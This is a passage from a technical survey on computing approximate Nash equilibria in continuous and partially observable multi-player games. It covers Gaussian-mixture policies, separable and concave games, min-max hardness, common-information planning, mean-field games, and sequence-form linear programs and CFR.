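$$\frac{M_1 + M_2}{2}\,\sigma^2,$$

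where $\sigma$ is the fixed standard deviation of the Gaussians and $M_i$ is the largest curvature of the payoff in player $i$'s action.

If the equilibrium mixes two distant actions, however, a single Gaussian can't approximate it. Kubíček and colleagues give the example of an equal mixture of −1 and 1. To see what this can cost, let player 1 choose any real number $x$ and player 2 choose $y$ in $[-1,1]$, and let player 1 win

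$$xy - (x^2-1)^2.$$

Playing −1 and 1 with equal probability gives player 1 an expected payoff of 0 against every $y$. Player 2 can hold player 1 to at most 0 by choosing $y = 0$, so the value is 0. This mixture is player 1's only optimal strategy, because any other strategy either has a nonzero mean, which player 2 can exploit, or sometimes incurs the penalty $(x^2-1)^2$.

A Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $v$ has an expected penalty of $3v^2 - 2v + 1$, which is smallest at $v = 1/3$, where it equals 2/3. A nonzero mean makes the worst case worse. The best single Gaussian therefore guarantees −2/3, and any pair of strategies in which player 1 uses a Gaussian has an NE-gap of at least 1/3. An equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at −1 and 1, each with standard deviation 0.1, guarantees about −0.04.

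In tests by Kubíček and colleagues, a single-Gaussian method failed to get close to equilibrium in Kuhn poker with continuous bets and in two versions of Blotto, though it did well in Leduc poker, a slightly larger toy game. Their own method, which mixes several Gaussians, came close in all four games. The 2024 method by Martin and Sandholm, which gives each player a fixed number of adjustable actions, failed with one action per player and improved with more. Diffusion models can represent mixtures with many peaks, and so can networks that take random noise as an extra input, like those in *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks* (2022).

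### Games with small equilibria

In some games, the form of the payoffs guarantees a small support. A game is separable if every payoff is a finite sum of products of functions of one action each. For two players, this means

$$u_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{m_1}\sum_{k=1}^{m_2} c_{i,jk}\, f_j(x)\, g_k(y).$$

All polynomial payoffs are separable. The distribution of $x$ affects expected payoffs only through the $m_1$ averages $\mathbb{E}[f_j(x)]$. By Carathéodory's theorem, a player can achieve any possible list of $m$ averages by mixing at most $m + 1$ actions. Stein and colleagues conclude that every separable game has an equilibrium in which each player mixes at most $m + 1$ actions, where $m$ is the number of averages for that player.

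Suppose two players choose points $x$ and $y$ on a circle of radius 1, one to maximise the squared distance between them and the other to minimise it. The squared distance is $2 - 2\,x \cdot y$, so its expected value depends only on each player's average position. Each player can play optimally by choosing uniformly from the whole circle or by choosing between two opposite points with equal probability.

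Stein and colleagues tighten the bound by defining the rank of a game, which counts only the averages that affect the other players' payoffs. In one of their examples, the payoffs are polynomials of degree three in each action. Counting powers gives a bound of five actions per player, while the ranks of 1 and 3 give bounds of two and four. In the equilibrium they computed, player 1 mixes the actions −1 and 0.1149, and player 2 always chooses 0.7166.

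These bounds give an algorithm for finding an ε-Nash equilibrium when two players each choose a number from an interval. It places a grid on each interval, tries every pair of small supports, and solves a linear program for each pair. With 100 grid points per player and ranks of 1 and 3, there are about $2 \times 10^{10}$ such pairs, compared with about $10^{60}$ pairs of arbitrary supports. For a fixed rank, the running time is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

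They also prove that a continuous game has finite rank only if it is separable, so the argument does not extend beyond separable games. High-dimensional games can be hard even when their payoffs are polynomial. Maximising a quadratic polynomial over $[0,1]^d$, which is a one-player game, is NP-hard.

### Concave games

If the action sets are compact and convex and each player's reward is continuous and concave in that player's own action, an equilibrium exists without randomisation. Each player's local optima are then global, so a stationary point is an equilibrium. Finding one can still be hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points*, Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022) proved that approximating an equilibrium of a concave game with many players is PPAD-complete, as is finding an equilibrium of a matrix game.

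Finding an equilibrium is at least as hard in concave games as in matrix games, since a matrix game becomes a concave game if the players' actions are their mixed strategies. Papadimitriou and colleagues showed that the problem remains hard even when the rewards are strongly concave polynomials of bounded degree and each coordinate of an action is confined to an interval. They also showed that the problem is no harder than PPAD for general concave games.

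In a two-player zero-sum game, concavity means that player 1 minimises and player 2 maximises a payoff $f(x,y)$ that is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$. This is enough for an algorithm to find an approximate equilibrium with a number of queries polynomial in $d$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where each query returns $f$ and its gradient at one point.

### Min-max problems without concavity

Without these conditions, researchers usually settle for a stationary point of $f$. In ordinary minimisation, gradient descent finds one with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries. Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis proved in 2021 that min-max problems can be much harder, but their proof relied on coupled constraints, where one player's available actions depend on the other's action. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that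 such problems can be PPAD-hard even when the payoff is a sum of products $x_j y_k$, if the two players face different constraints.

In most games, the actions available to one player don't depend on what the other chooses. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that finding a stationary point is PPAD-hard even then, with the players' actions $x$ and $y$ both in $[0,1]^d$. Earlier hardness proofs for equilibria made one player imitate the other, which fails in a zero-sum game because if one player gains by being close, the other gains by moving away. Their construction instead represents a circuit and encodes each bit in the distance between $x$ and $y$ in a block of coordinates. At a stationary point, either all the bits are consistent, which solves a hard circuit problem, or $x$ and $y$ nearly coincide in some block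 where they should differ, which solves another hard problem embedded in that block.

This result assumes that PPAD contains hard problems. In *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved without this assumption that algorithms that learn about $f$ only through queries need a number of queries exponential in $d$, even if ε shrinks only polynomially with $d$ and computation between queries is unlimited.

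| Payoff $f(x,y)$ | What an algorithm can find | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Convex in $x$, concave in $y$ | approximate equilibrium | polynomial in $d$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Not convex in $x$, concave in $y$ | local solution | polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Neither | stationary point | exponential in $d$ in the worst case |

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a stationary point is PPAD-hard even when the payoff is a quadratic polynomial with no squared terms and each variable appears in at most three products. The result also applies to finite games between two teams. Each variable can be the probability that one player chooses the first of two actions, with the minimising variables as one team and the maximising variables as the other. Since the payoff is linear in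 each variable, a stationary point is an approximate Nash equilibrium between the teams. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) shows that finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players on each team. Whether the problem stays hard for a fixed ε is open.

High precision can be hard to reach even in low dimension when two players are opposed. With a single minimising player who chooses one number, bisection finds a stationary point to within $10^{-10}$ in about 34 queries. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) proves that with two opposed players who choose one number each, the queries a deterministic algorithm needs to reach precision $\varepsilon$ grow at least in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so every two further decimal places multiply the bound by ten. Even with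 full knowledge of $f$, the problem is hard for CLS, the class of problems that lie in PPAD and that local search can also solve, though perhaps very slowly.

In these min-max results, each player chooses a single action, not a mixture. The results matter for training because a player's action can be the weights of a neural network. The goal of gradient training is then a stationary point in the weights, and no method can find one efficiently for every smooth payoff.

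### Several steps and private histories

In a POMG with several steps, a policy must specify a probability measure over actions for every history. The previous section's three-step example has about 100 million histories, so describing a mix of just two actions at each history takes about 300 million numbers. Even with finitely many observations, a player who draws actions from a continuous distribution can reach uncountably many histories, because the player's own actions are part of the history.

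Some algorithms store a mixed policy as a list of complete deterministic policies. Suppose the players repeat the search game on a square three times, and after every round each sees where the other went. The searcher must remain unpredictable after every history, so an exact equilibrium needs at least $25^3 = 15{,}625$ sequences of searches. If the hider never learned where the searcher had looked, 25 sequences would be enough, because the searcher could choose one place at random and search it every round.

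Best responses also become harder to compute, because later choices can create local optima that the rewards alone do not have. Suppose a single player chooses $x$ and then $y$, both in $[-1,1]$, and receives $xy + 0.1x$. The reward is linear in each action, but the best $y$ is $1$ when $x$ is positive and $-1$ when $x$ is negative, so the value of the first choice is $|x| + 0.1x$. This has a local maximum of 0.9 at $x = -1$ and a global maximum of 1.1 at $x = 1$. In a POMG, the player also has to average over the hidden state and the other players' histories to evaluate each candidate action. Small losses from imperfect choices also add up over the horizon, as grid errors do.

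Gradient play is slower at rare histories because the probability of reaching a history multiplies the gradient there. In the game with payoff $xy$, players with step size 0.1 circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps. If they reach that game only one time in a hundred, each cycle takes about 6,300 steps. Different parts of a policy may therefore cycle at very different speeds.

How much a player loses by using a poor policy class depends on what the opponent sees. Suppose the players repeat the game that requires an equal mixture of −1 and 1, and player 2 sees player 1's past actions. If player 1 uses a single Gaussian at each history, it falls short by at least 2/3 in every round. If player 2 sees nothing, player 1 can avoid most of this loss by using its first action as a private coin toss. In the second round, player 1 uses a narrow Gaussian around 1 if the first action was positive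 and around −1 otherwise. This looks like the required mixture to player 2, who does not know the outcome of the toss.

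## When do shared information and fading memory make the computation feasible?

Approximate equilibria take much less computation to find if the players share most of what they learn and old observations soon stop mattering. Sharing makes backward induction possible again, and fading memory keeps the number of cases it has to cover small. Many games violate these assumptions.

### Planning from what everyone knows

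Backward induction fails in a POMG because a player's belief usually depends on the other players' policies. In 2013, Ashutosh Nayyar, Abhishek Gupta, Cédric Langbort and Tamer Başar found a way around this for some games with shared information. Their method splits what player $i$ knows at step $h$ into the common information $c_h$, which every player knows, and the private information $p_{i,h}$, which is the rest. It then works as follows:

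1. A virtual planner for each player sees only $c_h$. It cannot choose an action, because the best action may depend on $p_{i,h}$. It chooses a prescription instead, which gives an action for every possible value of $p_{i,h}$.
2. The player looks up the actual private information in the prescription and takes that action.
3. Some new information becomes common, and all planners update the same common belief, a probability distribution over the state and everyone's private information.

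The planners always know the same things, so they play a fully observed game in which prescriptions take the place of actions. If the common belief does not depend on the policies, backward induction solves this game. Restating the original game this way loses nothing, because every policy in the original corresponds to a way of choosing prescriptions that produces the same play.

For example, consider a two-round version of the rescue game in which the rescuers lose 2 points for splitting up. The rescuers send robots through the doors and learn the score only at the end. The victim stays put, and each rescuer gets a fresh signal each round. Between the rounds, the rescuers tell each other their first signals.

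In round 2, the two first signals are common information and each rescuer's new signal is private. Each planner has four deterministic prescriptions: always left, always right, follow the new signal, or do the opposite. If both first signals pointed left, the common belief in left is

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.94.$$

Sending both robots left regardless of the new signals then scores 8.8 on average, while following the signals scores 5.36. If the first signals disagreed, the belief is 0.5, and the rescuers should follow their new signals. Following the signals is also best in round 1, so the expected total is about 13.1.

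### When the common belief depends on policies

The belief of 0.94 depends only on the signals, not on how the rescuers used them. Liu and Zhang list five standard arrangements with this property.

| Arrangement | What is common | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | all observations and actions | nothing |
| One-step delay | everything up to the previous step | each player's newest observation |
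| One-way, one-step delay | all past actions, player 1's observations, and player 2's up to the previous step | player 2's newest observation |
| One player controls the state | the controller's observations and actions, and the other player's observations after $d$ steps | the other player's last $d$ observations |
| Nobody controls the state | all observations after $d$ steps | each player's last $d$ observations |

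With a one-step delay, everyone knows which actions have affected the state, so Bayes' rule can use those actions directly and doesn't need the policies that chose them. With a longer delay, a hidden action may already have changed the state, and the other players would have to guess it from the policy that chose it. The last two arrangements therefore require that hidden actions have no effect on the state.

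Poker does not fit any of these arrangements. The bets are common information and the cards are private, but what players can infer about a card from a bet depends on the bettor's policy.

Assuming that players share information can also change the game. If the evader's move in the pursuit game became common knowledge before the search, the pursuer would always find the evader. The evader would then always choose R, and the value would rise from 8/9 to 1.

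### The cost of exact planning

Let $C_h$ be the number of possible values of the common information at step $h$, and $P_h$ the number of combinations of the players' private information. Given the common beliefs, the algorithm of Liu and Zhang takes time

$$\max_h C_h \cdot \text{poly}(S, A, P_h, H, 1/\varepsilon),$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of joint actions, and "poly" stands for some polynomial. The algorithm goes through every value of $c_h$ and solves a one-shot game over prescriptions for each.

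The amount of computation grows only polynomially in $P_h$ because the algorithm never lists the prescriptions. A player with two actions and ten possible pieces of private information has 1,024 deterministic prescriptions, but ten probabilities describe any randomised one. Each player's expected return is linear in that player's own probabilities when the other players' prescriptions are fixed, which makes the one-shot games manageable.

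This does not yet avoid exponential time. Liu and Zhang prove that, if players have perfect recall,

$$C_h P_h \ge (OA)^{h-1},$$

where $O$ is the number of joint observations. The common and private information together contain everything the players remember, which is the complete record of observations and actions. Sharing moves parts of this record from $P_h$ to $C_h$ without making it any shorter. For two players with two actions and two observations each, $OA = 16$, so the product is at least 69 billion at step 10.

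### Observations that reveal the state

To do better, the algorithm has to discard old common information. This is safe if recent observations reveal enough about the state. Write $Z_h b$ for the distribution of the joint observation when the state has distribution $b$. A game is $\gamma$-observable if, at every step and for all beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

$$\|Z_h b - Z_h b'\|_1 \ge \gamma\, \|b - b'\|_1.$$

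Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values, and $\gamma$ is a positive number unrelated to the discount factor. The condition means that different beliefs about the state must lead to noticeably different predictions of what the players will see.

A sensor that shows the true state with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise shows a random one satisfies the condition exactly. A rescuer's signal is such a sensor with $\gamma = 0.6$. It is correct 80% of the time, because the 40% of signals that are random still show the correct side half the time.

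The condition fails when two states look the same to everyone, as three of the four cells do in the example by Kaelbling and colleagues. It also fails whenever there are more states than joint observations. But it applies only to the players' observations taken together, so it can hold even if one player sees nothing, as long as the others see enough.

Liu and Zhang prove that sharing and observability are both needed. With only one of them, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium or even a coarse correlated equilibrium is PSPACE-hard, including in zero-sum games and games with a common reward. With a common reward, players who share everything but have uninformative observations act as one player in a hard POMDP. If player 2 instead sees the state exactly but has only a dummy action and cannot tell player 1 anything, the joint observation reveals the state, but player 1 can still face any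 POMDP.

### Combining both assumptions

Under both assumptions, Liu and Zhang find approximate equilibria in quasi-polynomial time for all five arrangements, as long as the delay $d$ grows at most logarithmically with $H$. Their algorithm keeps only the last $L$ steps of common information. It approximates the current belief by starting with a uniform belief $L$ steps ago and updating it with Bayes' rule.

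The uniform starting point is usually wrong, but observability makes the error shrink exponentially on average. With a one-step delay, the average error in the belief is at most $\epsilon'$ if

$$L \ge C\gamma^{-4} \log(S/\epsilon')$$

for some constant $C$. There are at most $(OA)^L$ windows of this length. Since $L$ grows only logarithmically with the required precision, the running time is quasi-polynomial.

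Three errors contribute to the NE-gap of the resulting policies:

$$\varepsilon = 2H\epsilon_r + H^2\epsilon_z + H\epsilon_e.$$

Here $\epsilon_r$ is the error in the predicted rewards, $\epsilon_z$ is the error in predicting which information will become common next, and $\epsilon_e$ is the error in solving each one-shot game. The belief error bounds both $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_z$. For $H = 10$, a belief error of 0.0004 and $\epsilon_e = 0.005$ give a total of 0.098.

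The truncated belief needs to be accurate only on average. It may be far off after some rare histories, but these errors have little effect on the NE-gap, which is itself an average. An approximation that is accurate after every history may need exponentially many cases, even in an observable game.

The factor $\gamma^{-4}$ is a serious practical limitation. It is about 8 for $\gamma = 0.6$ but 10,000 for $\gamma = 0.1$, where the guaranteed window is probably longer than the game. The number of players also matters because $O$ and $A$ count joint observations and actions. Ten players with two observations and two actions each have about a million combinations per step.

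The type of equilibrium depends on the rewards:

| Rewards | What the algorithm finds |
|---|---|
| Two players, zero-sum | ε-Nash equilibrium |
| Common reward | ε-Nash equilibrium, which may not be the best joint policy |
| General | ε-approximate correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium |

With general rewards, the algorithm computes correlated rather than Nash equilibria because finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in a one-shot game. With a common reward, finding the best joint policy would require choosing the best combination of prescriptions at each step, which Liu and Zhang show is NP-hard even for two players. The return is linear in each player's prescription separately, but improving one prescription at a time can stop at a combination that isn't the best, as it did for the two rescuers.

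The best joint policy can be computed in quasi-polynomial time under further assumptions. One sufficient assumption is that the players' private information is nested, so that player 2 knows everything player 1 knows, player 3 knows everything player 2 knows, and so on.

### Forgetting over an infinite horizon

Liu and Zhang shorten only the common information, and their error bound grows with the horizon. In an infinite-horizon game, private information may also grow without limit. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* shortens both, keeping the last $\ell$ additions to each. This gives a finite Markov game whose states are windows of common information and whose actions are prescriptions for windows of private information. This game has a stationary equilibrium, which the players can use in the original game by ignoring information older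 than the windows.

The paper keeps the assumption that the common belief does not depend on policies, and adds that old information fades:

- $f(\ell)$ bounds the error that truncation causes in the common belief.
- $f_i(\ell)$ bounds the error in player $i$'s own belief, which also uses private information.
- $g(\ell)$ bounds the effect of older private information on what becomes common next.

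All three must go to zero as $\ell$ grows. The first two conditions are forms of filter stability, where "filter" means the rule that updates a belief. If rewards lie between $-\bar r$ and $\bar r$, and $\delta$ is the discount factor, the truncated equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original game with

$$\varepsilon(\ell) = \frac{2\bar r}{(1-\delta)^2}\left(4f(\ell) + \max_i f_i(\ell) + 4\delta\, g(\ell)\right).$$

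The proof shows that short-memory policies earn almost the same in the original and truncated games, and that a player facing opponents with such policies gains little from a longer memory. So if a deviation were very profitable in the original game, there would also be a profitable deviation in the truncated game, and there is none.

In the paper's example, one player controls a hidden state and everyone sees the same noisy signal of it. Suppose there are two states and the controlling player has two actions, one that keeps the state with probability 0.6 and one that switches it with probability 0.6. Each move shrinks the difference between any two beliefs to $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ of its size. If the signal is correct with probability 0.8, reading it can enlarge the remaining difference by a factor of at most $0.8/0.2 = 4$. The influence of old information is therefore multiplied by at most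 $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$ per step, which gives $f(\ell) = f_i(\ell) = 0.8^\ell$. In this example, $g = 0$.

With $\bar r = 1$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the bound is $1000 \times 0.8^\ell$, which first drops below 0.1 at $\ell = 42$. Two signals and two actions make four possible additions to the common information at each step, so there are $4^{42} \approx 2 \times 10^{25}$ windows of this length. The paper gives no algorithm for solving the truncated game.

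This argument can fail when the sensor is more accurate. If the signal is correct with probability 0.9, the enlargement factor is 9 and the product is 1.8, so the calculation no longer proves that old information fades. It may still fade, because an accurate signal reveals the current state and makes the past irrelevant. $\gamma$-observability relies on this effect and works best with precise sensors. This calculation instead relies on the state continuing to change at random, so it fails for a hidden fact that never changes, such as a dealt card, because old evidence about it stays as relevant as new evidence.

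### Potential games without communication

Players sometimes don't need to share information. In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, players have separate states and interact only through their rewards. Each player's observations depend only on their own state, so their belief about that state depends only on their own history.

The paper requires the rewards to have a potential, which is a function $\phi_h(s,a)$ that changes by exactly as much as player $i$'s reward when only player $i$'s state and action change. If all players share the same reward, that reward is itself a potential. Some games with partly conflicting interests also have one, such as certain electricity markets in which customers adjust their demand.

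Filter stability here means that if two beliefs are updated with the same action and observation, the distance between them shrinks to at most $1-\rho$ times what it was. Suppose each player uses only the last $m$ observations and the actions between them. An equilibrium of the resulting finite game has an NE-gap in the POMG of at most

$$8H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1},$$

even against players who remember everything.

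How long must the window be? If $1-\rho = 0.8$, old influence takes 21 steps to shrink by a factor of 100. With 3 observations and 3 actions, a window of 21 observations and the 20 actions between them has

$$3^{41} \approx 3.6 \times 10^{19}$$

possible values. The exponent in the bound is $m-1$, so the bound actually requires one more step and nine times as many windows. A factor of 100 is also not enough in a long game. For $H = 100$ and rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 takes $m = 52$. Faster forgetting helps enormously: if $1-\rho = 0.3$, four steps shrink old influence by a factor of 100, and a window of four observations has only 2,187 possible values.

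The players do not need to know the game in advance. They all run the same algorithm, which repeats these steps:

1. Play many times with the current policy, occasionally choosing a random action.
2. Estimate from one's own record which windows follow which, and the average reward of each action in each window.
3. Work backwards to find the best action for each window.
4. Shift the policy slightly towards those actions.

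If all players switched completely to their best actions at once, they might cycle without settling. When they shift only slightly, each round of improvements raises the potential, which is bounded above. Truncating the histories makes this only approximately true, because a player's gain and the change in potential may differ by up to $8H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1}$. Progress can therefore stop once the remaining gains are about that small.

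Both the computing time and the number of plays are quasi-polynomial, and neither is exponential in the number of players. The guarantee requires every observation to have some minimum probability in every state, which players can ensure by adding noise to their own observations. It also requires the learned policies to visit the windows that a best response would visit. This is difficult to check beforehand because it depends on policies the algorithm has not yet produced.

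The assumption that each player has a separate state excludes robots that can block each other's way. The assumption that the game has a potential function excludes most games between opponents, including the pursuit game, where the players' successive improvements form a cycle.

A recurrent neural network can also shorten a history. *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Yang and Doan, 2026) studies players who share some information and summarise it in a finite internal state, which could be a window or the output of such a network. Each player improves its policy with a form of gradient ascent. After $T$ updates, the average NE-gap is at most a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ plus an error caused by the summary.

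The summary error depends on $d_b$, the largest distance between the belief based on all common information and the belief based on the summary alone. For small $d_b$, the error is proportional to $\sqrt{d_b}$, so halving the error requires reducing $d_b$ to a quarter of its value. Yang and Doan look for an equilibrium only among policies that use these summaries, and they assume that players know exactly how much better or worse each action is than their current policy.

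### Learning an unknown game

Players who do not know the game's probabilities have to learn them by playing, and uninformative observations can make this take far too many plays. Liu and colleagues therefore consider weakly revealing games, in which different distributions over states always produce different distributions of joint observations. To make this condition robust, they require the smallest singular value of the observation matrix to be at least some $\alpha > 0$, which limits how much the matrix can shrink the difference between two distributions.

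A version of the condition that uses several consecutive observations holds in more games. The one-step condition fails in the four-cell example because three cells look identical. But moving east from these cells reaches the goal with probability 0, 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, and moving west reaches it with probability 0, 0.1 and 0.9. Two consecutive observations are therefore enough to tell apart any two distributions over the cells. The number of plays needed can grow exponentially with the number of observations the condition requires.

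The learning algorithm, called optimistic maximum likelihood estimation, controls all the players and repeats four steps:

1. Keep every model of the game that explains the data almost as well as the best one.
2. For each joint deterministic policy, calculate the highest return that any of these models allows each player.
3. Find an equilibrium of the one-shot game with these optimistic returns.
4. Play it once and add the observations and actions to the data.

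If the optimistic returns are accurate, the policies are close to an equilibrium of the real game. If not, playing them produces data that help eliminate the wrong models. The sum of the NE-gaps over $k$ plays grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$, so the average gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$. The number of plays needed to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and polynomial in the number of states, joint actions and joint observations.

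Step 2 goes through all joint deterministic policies, whose number is doubly exponential in $H$. The result therefore shows that a modest amount of data contains enough information to find an equilibrium, but not that an algorithm can find one efficiently.

The learner may also need too much data if it controls only one player and never sees what the opponents observe and do. Liu and colleagues construct two-player zero-sum games, with size proportional to a number $L$, in which the learner has at least a 1/2 probability of falling short of the game's value by a constant amount per play until it has played about $2^L$ times. For $L = 30$, that is about a billion plays. This happens even though the opponent uses one deterministic policy that the learner knows, and only the observation probabilities are unknown. The joint observation reveals the state as well as possible ($\alpha = 1$), but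 the learner's own part of it may be uninformative.

The difficulty disappears if players can watch replays that show everyone's observations and actions, as they can in many video games. A variant of the algorithm then has a total shortfall proportional to $\sqrt{k}$, whatever the opponents do. The shortfall is relative to what the learner could guarantee against the worst opponents. Doing as well as the best response to the opponents' actual strategies can still take exponentially many plays.

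Being weakly revealing in a single step is nearly the same as being observable. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, introduced the weakly revealing condition for a single player and proved that

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{S}} \le \gamma \le 4\sqrt{O}\,\alpha.$$

Liu and Zhang prove that, with enough sharing, learning is also computationally feasible. Their algorithm learns an unknown game in quasi-polynomial time from a quasi-polynomial number of plays. It estimates how likely each piece of private information is given the recent common information, and what the players will observe next after each joint action. It can then calculate the effect of any prescription from these two estimates without trying every one, which would take exponentially many plays.

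### Many small players

Having many players can make the computation easier if each has only a tiny effect on the others, although large numbers are usually an obstacle. Suppose thousands of households have batteries with unreliable charge meters, and the price of electricity depends on the average charge. With 10,000 households, one household can change the average by at most 0.01 percentage points. If the batteries' charges fluctuate independently, the standard deviation of the average is at most half a percentage point. Each household can therefore treat the average as a known sequence of numbers and plan only around its own battery.

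In *Approximate Nash Equilibria in Partially Observed Stochastic Games with Mean-Field Interactions*, Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2017) analyse games in which players have separate states and receive noisy observations of their own state. Other players affect them only through the mean field, the distribution of all players' states. The analysis includes games with continuous states, observations and actions.

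In the limit of infinitely many players, the mean field follows a fixed path $\mu_0, \mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$ that no single player can change. A mean-field equilibrium is a policy and a path such that the policy is optimal for one player given the path, and the path results when everyone uses the policy. Each player thus faces a POMDP and needs a belief only about their own state, not about what the others have seen or done.

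Saldi and colleagues prove that a mean-field equilibrium exists if the costs are bounded and continuous, the set of actions is compact, the transition and observation probabilities vary continuously, and some technical conditions hold. The condition on observations is the strictest. It requires that a small change in the state change the distribution of observations only slightly in total variation. Observations with Gaussian noise satisfy this condition. The existence proof can cover perfect sensors, which violate it, as a separate case.

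In the game with $N$ players, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a number $N(\varepsilon)$ such that, if $N \ge N(\varepsilon)$ and everyone uses the mean-field policy, their policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium. This result needs further assumptions, including that the policy is deterministic and continuous in the observations. A deviating player may use all of their own past observations. Letting them also use their own past actions would not help them, since a deterministic best response does not need those actions.

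The theorem does not give the size of $N(\varepsilon)$, so it cannot show whether 500 players, for example, are enough. It also does not provide a fast algorithm, since finding the policy still requires solving a POMDP whose path $\mu$ depends on the solution. If there are several mean-field equilibria, the players also have to agree on one. Saldi and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique under several conditions, including a monotonicity condition, which roughly means that players prefer to avoid crowds.

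The approximation fails when a single player has a large effect on another, as when a pursuer is chasing one particular evader or a household is next to a huge factory. It also requires the randomness to be independent across players, because a storm that drains every battery at once moves the average by the same amount however many households there are.

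## How can two-player zero-sum games be solved to a stated error?

Opponents rarely share what they observe, so the methods of the previous section seldom apply to them. But if a game has two players whose rewards are exactly opposed, an algorithm can still find approximate equilibrium policies and bound their error. Its running time usually grows exponentially with the horizon.

### Two guarantees that certify ε

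In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives player 1 the same return $v$ and equilibrium policies are interchangeable, so each player can look for a good policy separately. Suppose player 1 has a policy that earns at least $L$ against every opponent, and player 2 has a policy that holds every opponent to at most $U$. Then $L \le v \le U$, and the two policies form a $(U-L)$-Nash equilibrium, because player 1 earns at least $L$ and can earn at most $U$ by deviating. The same argument applies to player 2.

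These guarantees are 0.8 for the signal-following pursuer and 8/9 for the evader with $p = 1/9$. Their difference is the NE-gap of 4/45 found earlier, but this calculation does not require knowing the exact equilibrium. With general rewards, two such guarantees do not bound the NE-gap, because limiting player 1's return does not guarantee player 2 any particular return.

### A linear program over sequences

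A player's return is not a linear function of a behavioural policy, because the probability of a course of play multiplies the player's own probabilities from successive steps. In the 1990s, Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel avoided this problem by choosing different variables. For each history $\tau_1$ of player 1 and each action $a_1$, let $x(\tau_1, a_1)$ be the product of the probabilities with which player 1 chooses $a_1$ and all the earlier actions in $\tau_1$. These numbers must be non-negative and satisfy

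$$\sum_{a} x(o_1, a) = 1, \qquad \sum_{a} x\bigl((\tau_1, a_1, o'), a\bigr) = x(\tau_1, a_1).$$

The first equation holds for every first observation $o_1$. The second holds for every later history, and means that the values of $x(\tau_1, a_1)$ for the possible next actions sum to the probability of the sequence so far. Dividing $x(\tau_1, a_1)$ by its sum over all actions at $\tau_1$ gives the behavioural policy.

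Let $y(\tau_2, a_2)$ be the same kind of variable for player 2. The return is then

$$V_1 = \sum x(\tau_1, a_1)\, R(\tau_1, a_1, \tau_2, a_2)\, y(\tau_2, a_2),$$

where $R$ is the expected reward at that step multiplied by the probability of the chance events that lead to it. For a fixed $y$, this is linear in $x$.

Player 1 wants the $x$ with the best worst case. To express the worst case, the program adds one variable $w(\tau_2)$ for each history of player 2. It stands for what player 1 will still earn from there, weighted by the probability that chance and player 1 allow that history. The program maximises the sum of $w$ over player 2's first observations, subject to the equations for $x$ and to

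$$w(\tau_2) \le \sum_{\tau_1, a_1} x(\tau_1, a_1)\, R(\tau_1, a_1, \tau_2, a_2) + \sum_{o'} w(\tau_2, a_2, o')$$

for every history and action of player 2. Since $w(\tau_2)$ can be no larger than the right side for any $a_2$, player 2 in effect picks the action that is worst for player 1.

With the pursuer as the maximising player and the dummy moves left out, the pursuit game becomes a program with five variables: maximise $w$ subject to

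$$w \le 1.6\,x(\ell, L) + 0.4\,x(r, L), \qquad w \le 0.2\,x(\ell, R) + 0.8\,x(r, R),$$

where the two variables for each signal add up to 1. The first inequality is for an evader at L and the second for an evader at R. The solution is $x(\ell, L) = 5/9$, $x(r, L) = 0$ and $w = 8/9$.

If each player has two actions and two observations, the program has 1,364 variables $x$ at $H = 5$ and about 1.4 million at $H = 10$. The table $R$ grows faster because it covers pairs of sequences, with up to 1.1 million entries at $H = 5$ and 1.2 trillion at $H = 10$.

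Regret minimisation works on the same game tree without solving a linear program. In its best-known form, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), introduced in 2007, the two policies play each other over many rounds. After each round, the algorithm calculates at every history how much more the player would have earned from each action, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent lead play there. It adds up these regrets and chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals, so totals of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0. The policies may keep cycling, but their averages approach an equilibrium. If each player's average regret is at most ε, the average policies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. The bound on regret shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so reducing the error tenfold can take a hundred times as many rounds. A faster variant, CFR+, is the usual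 baseline in experiments.

### A planner who tracks both players' histories

The linear program treats the game as one large problem. Olivier Buffet, Aurélien Delage, Jilles Dibangoye and their co-authors instead split it into steps, as dynamic programming does. Their method imagines a planner who knows both players' policies up to step $h$, but not what has actually happened. The planner tracks the occupancy state $\sigma_h$, which is the probability of each pair of histories. If the players then choose actions according to $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the next occupancy state is

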